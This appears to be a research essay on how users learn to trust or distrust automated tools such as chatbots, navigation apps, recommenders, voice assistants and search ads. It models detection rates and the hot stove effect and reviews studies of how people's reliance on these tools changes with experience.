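Most everyday users notice some errors and miss others. Let $d$ be a user's detection rate, and suppose she counts every answer as a success unless she notices an error in it. If the tool is right with probability $p$, the error rate she sees is

$$e = (1-p)\,d$$

These apparent successes and failures can replace the true ones in the long-run formula from Guo and Yang's model. If a failure counts $w$ times as much as a success, trust settles at

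$$T_\infty = \frac{1-e}{(1-e) + w\,e}$$

Take a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time and a user who gives failures triple weight. If she notices every error, her trust settles at the 0.75 calculated earlier, which is too low. If she notices one error in five, the tool appears to fail only 2 per cent of the time, and her trust settles at 0.98/(0.98 + 0.06), or about 0.94, which is too high. Trust equals reliability when

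$$d = \frac{1}{1+(w-1)\,p}$$

This user gives each failure she notices 2.8 times the weight of a success, so her trust is correct if she notices 1/2.8, or about 36%, of the errors. It is then correct only because missing almost two-thirds of the errors offsets her overreaction to the rest. If she gave failures and successes equal weight, she would have to notice every error for her trust to be correct.

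| Share of errors noticed | Trust in a tool that is right 90% of the time | 70% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The triple weight and the detection rates are illustrative assumptions, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Settled trust depends on how often the tool fails multiplied by how often the user notices, so users can't tell a good tool with obvious errors from a bad one with hidden errors. In the table, someone who notices a fifth of the errors made by a tool that is right half the time settles at a trust of 0.75, the same as someone who notices every error made by a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time. A user who notices only one error in 20 trusts all three tools almost equally.

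Improving a tool can therefore make a user's trust in it less well calibrated. Suppose a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and its user notices 40 per cent of its errors. Her trust settles at 0.79, almost matching the tool's accuracy. A new version makes half as many errors, but they are more plausible, so she notices only 20 per cent of them. Her trust rises to 0.94, although the tool is right 90 per cent of the time.

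However, people may not assume an answer was right just because no one told them it was wrong. *Constructivist Coding*, a study of decisions with selective feedback, found that people reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. The selective feedback did not impair their performance. A user who knows that chatbots invent facts might likewise treat an unchecked answer as only probably right. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues is inconclusive on this point. Reliance did not rise when participants received no feedback, but it was already so high that a small rise would have been hard to detect.

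### How trust reduces checking

A user's detection rate can change over time because it depends partly on how often she checks. Lee and See pointed out that people check less when they trust more. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises later evidence that people who supervise machines were more likely to become complacent when a system was highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when an aid was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

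Checking less can be sensible, because checking takes time and helps only when there is an error to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, shows that a person who expects fewer errors should spend less time looking for them. It predicts that once a tool is good enough, even workers who judge its error rate correctly will let through about as many errors when it improves further, because they will check less. A worker who expects too few errors will work faster and let more errors through.

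Checking less is risky because it also reduces the evidence that could lower trust. Suppose the user of the 90 per cent reliable tool checks a share of its answers equal to her doubt, $1-T$. She catches every error in the answers she checks and counts all other answers as successes. She starts with a success count of 8 and a failure count of 2, so her trust is 0.80 and she checks one answer in five. Each error she catches adds 3 to her failure count, so each use adds 3 × 0.1 × $(1-T)$, or 0.3$(1-T)$, on average. Her doubt shrinks because keeping it level would require adding roughly $1-T$ per use. After 100 uses, her trust is about 0.96 and she checks about one answer in 27. Her trust keeps rising towards 1, although the tool still fails once in every ten uses. Under these assumptions, trust rises towards 1 for any tool that is wrong less than a third of the time.

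*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which a similar loop raised over-reliance from 0.30 to 0.51 and cut the rate of checking from 0.29 to 0.004. The simulated users also imitated one another, which made the collapse worse. The simulation shows that such a collapse is possible, but its numbers don't come from data about real people and can't establish how common it is. Errors that become apparent without checking would slow or stop the loop.

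A user can escape the loop by counting errors only among the answers she has checked. If she checks 20 of 200 answers at random and finds 2 wrong, she will estimate the error rate at 10 per cent. If she counted the 180 unchecked answers as successes, her estimate would be 1 per cent. Checking fewer answers makes the first estimate less precise but does not bias it. If she checks only the answers that look suspicious, however, she will overestimate the error rate. She also needs a fair number of checks, because even if the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 random answers contain no errors. If she still gives each failure triple weight, her trust will settle too low.

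### The hot stove effect

People who distrust a tool face the opposite problem, because if they avoid it, they won't find out that they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after someone who burns her hand on a stove and never goes near it again, so she doesn't learn that it has cooled. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they reject some good options after an unlucky start and never gather the evidence that would change their minds. In an example from *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a diner who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers her mistake, but a diner who underrates it stays away, so she doesn't discover hers.

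Suppose 1,000 people each try a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, and anyone who sees an error in the first two uses stops after the second. On average, 810 people see two right answers and continue, and they eventually learn that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. Of the 190 who leave, 180 saw one right answer and one wrong, so they estimate its reliability at 50 per cent, and 10 saw two wrong answers, so they estimate it at zero. The average estimate across all 1,000 people is about 82 per cent, although nobody gave failures extra weight.

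Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias also arises when people use a disappointing option less, rather than quitting it altogether. In his example, the results of an option vary around an average of zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. The ten further results typically pull an early average of +1 down to about 0.17, while the single further result pulls an early average of −1 up only to about −0.67. Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones, and about 59 per cent of learners end up underrating the option. The bias fades with enough further tries, so a user who cuts back should eventually correct a wrong impression, but one who deletes the app will not.

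*Why So Cynical?* supports this account with an experiment on trust between people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. Participants who learned what every stranger would have done were less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted.

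But missing information is only part of the explanation. In the experiments in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option became better or worse partway through. When participants saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 67 per cent of the time after a decline and 44 per cent after an improvement. When they saw the results of both options, the figures were 64 and 52 per cent, so the gap narrowed but did not close. A person who gave up on a chatbot two years ago may be slow to return even if friends show her that it has improved.

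The hot stove effect suggests that too much trust should correct itself when errors are obvious, as with a navigation app's wrong turns, because trusting users keep using the tool and see how it performs. When users can't recognise errors, both too much trust and too little can last.

### Rare failures

Even when a tool's errors are obvious, a user may not have seen one yet. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared learning about a risk by reading with learning about it through experience. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half clicked on two buttons to sample outcomes for as long as they liked, then chose one gamble to play for real money.

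In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had sampled it. Across all six choices, students who learned from experience acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted, mainly because they had seen too few of them. They typically sampled only 15 outcomes, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

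Negativity bias affects only people who have noticed a failure, so it need not conflict with this. Suppose a chatbot invents a source once in every 100 answers. About 60 per cent of people who ask it 50 questions will see no invented source. If people recognise only one in five invented sources, about 90 per cent will notice none in 50 questions. Most users would then trust the chatbot's sources too much, while the few who noticed an invented one might trust them too little.

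Psychologists disagree about whether people also give rare events too little weight once they have seen them. Hertwig and colleagues considered a second cause, that people may give too much weight to recent outcomes and so too little to an old failure. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe systematic differences between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the difference reversed once they accounted for biases in what people had sampled. If small samples are the main cause, longer use should help, but slowly, because users don't notice many of the errors. A user who asks the chatbot five questions a day and recognises one in five invented sources would notice her first invented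 source after 100 days on average.

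## What do drivers learn from a navigation app that sends them the wrong way?

Drivers notice many of a navigation app's errors within minutes, so experience should help them match their trust to its reliability more than it does with most everyday tools. But the app can pick an open, safe road that takes five minutes longer than another, and a driver who follows it never sees the faster route.

### Wrong turns and slow routes

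A driver almost always notices when a navigation app sends her to a closed road, but almost never notices when it picks a slower route. Suppose the app predicts a 30-minute trip and she arrives after 30 minutes, when a parallel road would have taken 25. She can see that the prediction was accurate, but not that the route was a poor choice. She may also blame the app for good advice if an accident stretches the trip to 45 minutes, even though every other road would have taken 50. Her trust therefore depends mostly on how often the app goes visibly wrong.

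She could compare two routes by alternating between them, but traffic varies so much that this would take months. If the app's route averages 28 minutes and her usual one 30, and each varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, she would typically need about 50 trips on each route before the gap between her two averages reached twice its standard error. That is roughly five months of morning commutes. She would also have to write the times down, because impressions are unreliable. Ramos, who studied travellers' route choices with GPS data, found that people usually considered their preferred routes reliable even when these were among the least reliable, and were willing to stick to them even after long delays.

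### Simulated trips with inaccurate traffic reports

In a simulator, researchers know the best route and decide how often the system is wrong. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes an experiment in which Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz measured how much error drivers would accept. The 48 participants, who all knew Seattle, watched video of real streets as they made two simulated trips across Seattle and two across New City, an invented place with the same road layout.

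Each trip had seven stretches of road. Drivers had to ask the system about the traffic on a stretch before taking it, and then saw whether the report was right. On the first two trips, every report was right. On the last two, some drivers got two wrong reports out of seven (71 per cent accuracy) and the others got four (43 per cent). Drivers started each trip with a possible bonus of $15 and lost half of what remained whenever they ran into heavy traffic. They also lost smaller sums for slower choices.

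Drivers' trust fell after a wrong report and rose again when the next reports were right. It recovered less among drivers who got four wrong reports per trip, and they ended up more confident in themselves than in the system. Drivers still found the reports useful when 71 per cent were accurate. When the reports became unreliable, drivers asked for about 35 per trip instead of 27. This is the opposite of the loop in which users who trust a system stop checking it, although these drivers checked only by asking the same system again.

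Some of the wrong reports were harmless because they warned of heavy traffic on a road that turned out to be clear. Trust was about the same after these (71 out of 100) as after reports that led drivers into a jam (69). On real roads, drivers would seldom discover the harmless errors, since they avoid roads that the app shows as congested. The simulator therefore gave them more feedback than they would get in daily life. It also showed them only a system that got worse. Kantowitz and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment over several days.

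In another simulation, Vaughn, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (1993, *Experimental Analysis and Modeling of Sequential Route Choice*) asked people to choose routes repeatedly on a computer, with advice that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Vaughn and colleagues concluded that drivers quickly learned how accurate the advice was and adjusted their behaviour, and found evidence of an accuracy threshold below which drivers ignored the advice and above which they readily followed it. This can be good calibration if the threshold lies where the advice becomes better than the driver's own choice. Drivers were also much more willing to follow advice that put them on a freeway.

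*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) describes a 2003 experiment by de Vries and colleagues. Participants completed ten route-planning trials by hand and ten with an automatic planner, then chose between the two methods for six more. When the planner had made more errors, they rated it lower, bet less money and chose it less often. Overall, they tended to prefer planning by hand.

Telling drivers how reliable an aid is may affect their driving less than letting them use it. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* found that an aid's stated reliability had no significant effect on how people drove, while repeating the task improved their performance. But measures such as speed and time taken do not directly show whether anyone followed the aid's directions.

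### Overriding the app on familiar roads

Knowing an area lets drivers judge a route before they take it, but it can also lead them to rely too little on accurate information. In an experiment by Kantowitz and colleagues, even when every traffic report was right, drivers lost an average of $10.34 of their bonus per trip in Seattle, which they knew, compared with $8.67 in New City. They asked for about as many reports in both places and trusted the system about equally. But they were more confident in their own judgement in Seattle (77 out of 100, against 72), and apparently gave the reports less weight because they already had a picture of the traffic there.

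Earlier simulator studies reached different conclusions about whether drivers follow less advice when they know the roads. Bonsall and Parry (1991) scored advice by dividing the shortest possible time via the advised route by the shortest time via any route. Higher scores mean worse advice, so a 30-minute route scores 1.2 if the best alternative takes 25 minutes. Drivers accepted less advice as its quality declined, and also as they got to know the invented road network. Allen and colleagues (1991) found that familiarity with a real area in California made no difference, but they suspected that even the drivers they had counted as locals did not know it well.

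Drivers on real roads often rely on their own knowledge over the app's recommendations. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and interviewed them. Drivers took the recommended route when they were in a hurry, but otherwise many preferred roads they knew. They rejected routes that used unfamiliar roads, seemed unsuitable for driving or ignored local conditions. On one trip, a driver skipped an indirect start that he considered unnecessary and went straight to the main road. Later, at a fork in the expressway, he took his regular route even though the app showed heavy traffic on it.

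Such overrides are worthwhile only if drivers choose the right moments. With two routes and similar stakes on each trip, a driver gains only if the app is wrong more than half of the times she overrides it. If the app picks the faster road on 80 trips out of 100 and she overrides it at random, she will end up on the slower road four times out of five. A driver who knows that a weekly market blocks a street can do much better, but one who simply likes her usual road may not, and she won't find out because she doesn't see how long the app's route would have taken.

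Habit probably accounts for many overrides. In a field trial of a smartphone app in Amsterdam, *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* found that travellers tended to stick to their preferred routes and habits rather than follow personalised advice. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information*, an experiment on real roads, compared two types of travel-time information. Once drivers knew the routes well, the type they received no longer made a significant difference.

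Records of which routes people take can also overstate how much they rely on an app, because someone who takes the recommended road may have been going that way anyway. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) includes this problem in a mathematical model of a planner that must learn how many travellers follow its advice. In the model, travellers who reject the advice take a default route, so the planner learns about compliance only when it recommends a different route. An app could therefore have a high acceptance rate but little influence if it mostly recommends roads that drivers would take anyway.

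### Everyday trouble and rare disasters

Drivers away from home have less local knowledge to check a route against. They can still learn from the errors they notice, but they may not learn much about the dangerous ones that way. In a 2012 video study, Brown and Laurier observed and interviewed people who used GPS in everyday driving. They described five kinds of "normal troubles" with destinations, routes, maps and positioning, the timing of instructions, and the system's inflexibility when a driver wanted to go another way.

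*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examined cases where navigation went badly wrong. The researchers searched a news database for articles published since 2010 and found reports of 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Two frequent complaints from everyday driving, inaccurate positioning and failure to adapt to deliberate detours, did not appear in these reports. Missing or incorrect details about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge, contributed to 53 per cent of the incidents whose technical cause the researchers could identify.

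A driver may spend months learning that her app announces turns too late without learning whether it will send her down a road that floods. One British family thought their device had found a shortcut and spent four days stuck on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. In a case like this, the driver notices no error until one has already caused harm.

Lin and colleagues could tell where the driver came from in some incidents, and 78 per cent of those involved people from outside the area. A woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and had assumed the road was fine. The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* (2025) collects news reports of shootings in Rio de Janeiro after apps directed drivers into gang-controlled areas. Residents would be more likely to recognise that danger.

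The 78 per cent figure does not show that visitors run a greater risk on each trip. People use navigation more when they are away from home, so visitors would make up a large share of incidents even if they were as careful as locals. The researchers couldn't classify the driver in 37 per cent of cases, and newspapers may over-report deaths. The articles also don't show how much these drivers trusted their devices before the incident or whether they relied on them less afterwards.

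### Does following directions weaken the ability to check them?

A driver needs to know the roads to spot a bad route, and following directions may keep her from learning them. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, cite earlier experiments in which people who travelled a route with GPS learned less about it than people who used a map or no aid. To test whether GPS use also affects spatial memory more generally, they studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal. The drivers had to remember which paths in two virtual mazes contained objects, with landmarks such as mountains to guide them. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures, with correlations of about −0.2.

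Only 13 of the 50 came back for a second test about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply on 3 of 11 measures, including drawing a map of a maze (correlation −0.52) and finding objects after the researchers had regrouped the paths (−0.68). The results for the other eight measures were compatible with no effect. With so few people, even the strongest correlation is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10).

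Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline. If poor navigators simply used GPS more, heavier users should have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they did not. But self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this study. In the first round of tests, people who claimed a better sense of direction did worse when the paths were in new groups. Poor navigators may therefore have relied more on GPS without realising how poor they were.

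Other research does not settle whether relying on GPS weakens spatial abilities or people with weaker abilities rely on it more. *How is GPS used?* reviews several studies that link dependence on GPS with weaker spatial abilities, and discusses competing explanations. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did not navigate worse in tests. They may use GPS because they lack confidence, regardless of how well they navigate. These studies measured memory and navigation, not whether people notice a bad recommendation, so they offer only indirect evidence that long use makes drivers worse at checking an app.

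### Six months with a navigation device

A European field trial comes closest to showing how drivers' views change over months. Karlsson, Skoglund and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of use, perceived benefits and reported effects*, describe how 582 drivers in Greece, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the UK used a navigation system in their own cars for six months. The drivers filled in questionnaires before, during and after the trial, and about 450 answered the last one.

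Drivers' attitudes toward the navigation systems became less positive on average, except in Sweden, and drivers found the systems less beneficial than they had expected. They complained of outdated maps, poor routes and badly timed instructions. Some adapted by using a system only for what it did well. One British participant could not use the system to get from A to B but still liked to see the surrounding streets on its map. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that varies by function.

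It's unclear whether use also declined. Karlsson and colleagues report a slight decrease, statistically reliable in Sweden and Spain, but their overall figures don't show one. The share of participants who said they used the system on fewer than a quarter of their journeys fell from slightly more than half during the trial to 45 per cent at the end. The mix of respondents may have changed, since almost a quarter of the original group did not complete the final questions on use.

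Even a clear decline in use would not prove that drivers had lost trust, because someone who mostly drives to work has little need for even good directions. In the final questionnaire, 68 per cent said they used the system when the route or destination was unfamiliar, and use was only weakly correlated with trust (0.32). In euroFOT, another European trial, drivers used navigation about 40 per cent of the time during a nine-month phase, and more often in unfamiliar places, according to ERTICO.

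The evidence that drivers' reliance comes to match an app's actual quality is mainly about errors they can see, and mainly from single sessions. There is little evidence of lasting overcorrection. Simulator drivers kept using a system that was wrong in two reports out of seven, and the disappointment in the European trial may have been a fair response to poor devices. Learning is more likely to stall when drivers can't see the alternative, as when the app repeatedly chooses a slightly slower road or a driver keeps taking a worse one out of habit. This is an inference from the missing feedback and from studies of habit, because no study described here tracked the same drivers' reliance against the measured quality of their routes for months.

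The European trial did not provide this evidence, because its published results include trust ratings only from the end of the trial and no measure of the systems' accuracy. To get it, researchers would need to record each recommended route, the driver's usual route and the one she chose, and the travel time for each. Navigation companies could use other drivers' journeys to estimate the times for the routes she didn't take.

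## What happens when mistakes are cheap, as with recommendations and voice assistants?

Recommenders and voice assistants make many mistakes that do little harm, and users usually notice them at once. A listener can skip a song she dislikes within seconds, whereas a driver who follows a bad route can lose half an hour. Someone who asks for a ten-minute timer and hears a pop song knows that the assistant got her request wrong. A film takes longer to judge, but by the end the viewer knows whether she liked it. Almost every use of these tools therefore gives people feedback that chatbot users often lack.

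With recommendations, the user also decides what counts as a mistake. A film is a bad suggestion only if the viewer doesn't enjoy it, whereas whether a road is closed doesn't depend on the driver's opinion. Anything that changes the viewer's reaction therefore also changes how accurate the tool seems.

When mistakes do little harm, it can be sensible to use a tool that is usually wrong. If a listener gains ten times as much from finding a song she likes as she loses by skipping a bad one, a recommender is worth using as long as more than one suggestion in 11 is good. Someone who keeps using it after a run of bad songs is not necessarily over-relying on it, and she may not trust it much, since she has so little to lose.

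Users don't notice the good suggestions that a recommender fails to make. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site created by researchers at the University of Minnesota, in which users reported how good they expected unseen films to be. According to *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), recommendations changed these expectations, and the expectations predicted which films people went on to watch. A user may therefore expect little of a film that the site ranks too low, never watch it and never find out that she would have liked it.

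### Ratings that move towards the prediction

MovieLens predicts how many stars a user will give a film, based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Cosley and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence users' ratings in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). In one experiment, users re-rated films they had rated before, and next to some of the films they saw a "prediction" that the researchers had set higher or lower than the earlier rating. Users repeated their earlier rating about 60 per cent of the time, and more often when the displayed prediction was accurate, according to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). When the prediction had been raised or lowered, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Some users changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release about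 the research from Innovations Report.

A second experiment used films that people had not rated before. Some users saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw only the system's real ones. Both groups tended to rate films towards the predictions they saw.

Users could still tell when a system was manipulating its predictions, and they were less satisfied when predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, who helped lead the research, concluded that a dishonest system gains influence in the short term but "you lose trust in the long term". The claim about long-term trust is an extrapolation, because the experiments recorded users' ratings and opinions but not whether they still used the site months later.

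People may have forgotten how much they liked an old film, which could partly explain the shift in ratings, but the shift also occurs when people rate something they have just experienced. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) raised or lowered predicted ratings by one star and displayed them in seven formats, including numbers, stars and graphics. In every format, people who saw raised predictions gave ratings that averaged 0.45 to 0.80 points higher than those from people who saw lowered ones. Numerical formats produced larger shifts than graphical ones.

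A simple formula shows how this affects what a user can learn. Suppose a viewer would give a film $x$ stars if she saw no prediction, the site predicts $P$, and her rating moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the prediction. Her rating $R$ and the error she perceives are then

$$R = x + \lambda(P - x), \qquad P - R = (1-\lambda)(P - x)$$

The raised and lowered predictions differed by two stars, so the shifts that Adomavicius and colleagues found correspond to a $\lambda$ between 0.22 and 0.40. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the site predicts five stars for a film that the viewer would otherwise have given three, she gives it 3.6, and the prediction seems to have missed by 1.4 stars instead of 2. If she counts only misses of 1.5 stars or more as mistakes, she won't count this one. A prediction's influence on ratings makes its errors look smaller but doesn't hide them completely, which may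 be why users in the 2003 experiments still noticed that some predictions were bad.

The viewer may be right about the film. If the high prediction made her enjoy it more, 3.6 is her honest opinion, and the number made the suggestion better. If the prediction changed only the rating she gave, she will overestimate the site's accuracy. Ratings alone can't distinguish these cases. She could try testing the site on films she already knows, but Cosley and colleagues first found the shift with such films.

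Other people's ratings aren't an independent check either, because the same predictions may have influenced them. Suppose a film that viewers would normally give three stars starts with ten fake five-star ratings, and the site displays the running average as its prediction. After 90 real viewers have rated the film, the average will be 3.2 if they ignore the prediction. If each viewer's rating moves 30 per cent of the way towards the displayed average, it will be about 3.4.

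Something similar may have happened on Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page. In *Joshua Porter on Recommendation Systems* (2006), the GroupLens research group discusses a story that paid promoters had pushed up with false votes. Many of the later votes may have been genuine, and the group suggests that the effect found by Cosley and colleagues helped keep the story on the front page.

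### Trust in a music recommender

People's trust in a recommender can follow its accuracy within minutes, even while it influences what they like. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, tested this with 30 people and analysed data from 28. Participants had rated 64 songs about three months earlier, so the researchers knew which ones each person liked. Before each song in the experiment, a message predicted whether the participant would like it. The participant then heard ten seconds of the song and rated it from 1 to 9. Each person heard 60 excerpts with each of three systems, whose predictions were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time.

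Participants rated their trust after every ten excerpts. They trusted the 80 per cent system most and the 20 per cent system least. This difference had already appeared by the first rating, and trust did not change reliably over the next 50 excerpts. People learned much faster here than in the experiments where they never found out whether a chatbot's answers were right.

The 20 per cent system was potentially as useful as the 80 per cent one, because a listener could expect the opposite of each prediction. Participants' pupil responses suggest that they learned to do this. When the 80 per cent system predicted dislike, their pupils widened more if they liked the song, whereas with the 20 per cent system they widened more if they disliked it, as predicted. The effects were modest, but they suggest that people can learn to use a bad system's predictions without trusting it.

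The predictions also affected how much people said they liked the songs. A message predicting dislike lowered the rating of songs they had liked by 0.78 points, and a message predicting enjoyment raised the rating of songs they had disliked by 0.55. When Cheung and colleagues compared ratings of the same songs, a prediction of dislike lowered the rating by about a quarter of a point more if it came from the 80 per cent system than from the 20 per cent one. They found no such difference for predictions of enjoyment.

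This could lead to a loop in which trusted predictions partly confirm themselves. But outside the laboratory, recommenders mostly present things they predict people will like, and the experiment found no sign that trust increased the influence of those predictions. Listeners also had to hear every excerpt, whereas a user at home can skip a song or leave the service.

### Little evidence from months of use

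Researchers have published almost nothing on how trust in a music, video or shopping recommender changes over months of poor suggestions. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) built POPROX, a news recommender that has emailed subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles since January 2025. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, they report finding "little to no published research" on how people's experience of recommenders develops over time. They also found no established answer to how long a change in the recommendations takes to affect users, or how long the effect lasts.

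POPROX could help fill the gap, because researchers can survey the same subscribers before, during and after an experiment. But Higley and colleagues report that very few subscribers engaged with the first weekly surveys. Clicks are a poor substitute for survey answers, since many people read only the headlines in a newsletter and may be satisfied without opening an article.

MovieLens provides a little evidence from everyday use. When the site let people choose between several recommendation algorithms, a quarter of its users tried the feature. Most of them switched only a few times and then settled on one. They may have found the algorithm that suited them best, or they may have stopped looking once they found one that was good enough. In the second case, they would have stopped adjusting their reliance too early, but they would have lost little if the algorithms were similar.

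### Voice assistants in the home

Researchers have followed people's use of voice assistants for longer, but mostly in small groups. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 users and found that their expectations were very different from how the assistants worked. Many would not use an assistant for complicated tasks, according to Finch's (2020) student summary of the study. This fits the idea that people narrow their use to a few functions that work, but interviews at one point in time can't show that users started with more tasks and gave up the ones that failed.

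*Once a kind friend is now a thing* (Cho, Lee and Lee, 2019) followed eight households for 12 weeks as they used an Amazon Echo for the first time. Diaries, surveys and interviews showed that people lost interest and eventually used the device very little. The voice interface, the speaker's physical form and its fixed place in the home all affected what people expected of it, so errors alone do not explain the decline. A general loss of interest also differs from narrowing use to reliable functions, because a household that has stopped using the speaker for almost everything may have dropped those functions too.

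Even households that keep using a speaker may get few chances to learn about its less common functions. Bentley and colleagues (2018) found that the median household gave 4.1 commands a day. If three of those are for music and timers, about one a day is left for everything else, and several people may share it. A speaker's log can also combine the habits of a parent who has given up on the device with those of a child who has just discovered it. For *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) therefore interviewed 18 families as well as collecting their Google Home logs, to understand how adults and children each used the device.

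People may also have used only a few functions from the start. Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed people about why they didn't use their smart speakers and identified four main obstacles. One was that the speakers couldn't handle complex tasks, which is a good reason to stop asking for them. Another was that speaking and listening were inefficient, so a user might prefer her phone even if the speaker made no mistakes. A third was that people had trouble finding out what the speaker could do, and someone who doesn't know a function exists can't have learned to distrust it. The fourth was that people had misleading ideas of how the speaker worked.

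The claim that people narrow their use to what works is therefore plausible, but these studies only partly support it. They provide better evidence that some people avoid complicated tasks and that others lose interest in the device altogether.

### When narrow use is good calibration

Someone who uses an assistant for only a few things can have well-calibrated trust in it. If the assistant gets timers right 98 per cent of the time but calendar entries only 25 per cent, a user who keeps using it for timers but stops using it for the calendar has trust with high specificity, in Lee and See's sense. She uses the assistant less overall, but relies on it for the tasks it does well.

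The functions that seem to work may not be the most accurate. A user could stop using the assistant for music, where it makes a few obvious mistakes, and keep asking it history questions, where it makes more mistakes but she doesn't notice them.

Narrow use can also become a mistake when the assistant improves. Suppose a successful calendar command saves the user 20 seconds compared with using her phone, and a failed one wastes 10. The function is worth using if it works more than a third of the time. At 25 per cent, she loses an average of 2.5 seconds per attempt and is right to stop. If an update raises the figure to 90 per cent, she would gain an average of 17 seconds per attempt, or about an hour and three-quarters over a year of using it once a day. But if she has stopped trying, she won't notice the update, which is known as the hot stove effect, and a decision that was correct when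 she made it becomes under-reliance.

She could avoid this by trying the function again from time to time, since one attempt a month would waste at most two minutes a year. After the update, each attempt would have a 90 per cent chance of success, so she would probably discover the improvement the first time she tried. Remembering to try is harder, especially if, as Long and Chilton found, people have trouble finding out what their speakers can do.

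## What do large experiments with search engines show about learning over months?

Search companies have run large, months-long field experiments of a kind missing for recommenders and voice assistants. Google's experiments concern the ads on its results pages. In a separate experiment, academic economists paid Google users to try Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

A search ad, like a film recommendation, is a suggestion that may or may not be useful. Clicking on it is a form of reliance, and people who click can usually tell within seconds whether the page offers what they wanted. If people can learn a tool's quality from months of ordinary use, they should be able to learn the quality of search ads.

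### How Google isolated what users had learned

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they measured this learning at Google. They call it "ads blindness" when people become less inclined to click on ads and "ads sightedness" when they become more inclined.

An ordinary experiment can't cleanly measure the effect of learning. If Google shows one group of users more ads than usual, their click rate per ad changes on the first day, before they have learned anything, because the page is different. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, sometimes by more than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

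In these experiments, the same users stayed in each group throughout a treatment that usually lasted about three months. Both groups then saw identical pages for a period. If they still behaved differently, the cause must be what they had seen before. Both groups also saw identical pages before the treatment, to check that they were alike to begin with.

This design gives no result until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a comparison group that they drew afresh each day from a large pool of users. People in this group saw the altered page that day but had almost always seen the normal page before. Each day, the long-term group and the fresh group therefore saw the same kind of page and differed only in their past experience.

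Suppose that on day 60 people who see the normal page click on 2.50 per cent of the ads, the fresh group clicks on 2.00 per cent and the long-term group on 1.95 per cent. The drop from 2.50 to 2.00 is the immediate effect of the altered page. The further drop to 1.95 is the effect of what the long-term group learned over two months.

Google's experiments tracked users through cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser, so anyone who cleared their cookies dropped out. The measured changes might therefore have occurred only in people who keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ad quality predicted the changes and there is no reason it would predict a fault in the tracking. Their argument supports the idea that users learned, but it can't show how the people who dropped out would have behaved.

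### The learning curve

According to the team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), people became more willing to click on ads after viewing or clicking on good ones, and less willing after bad ones. An ad's quality depended on how relevant it was and how good the page it led to was.

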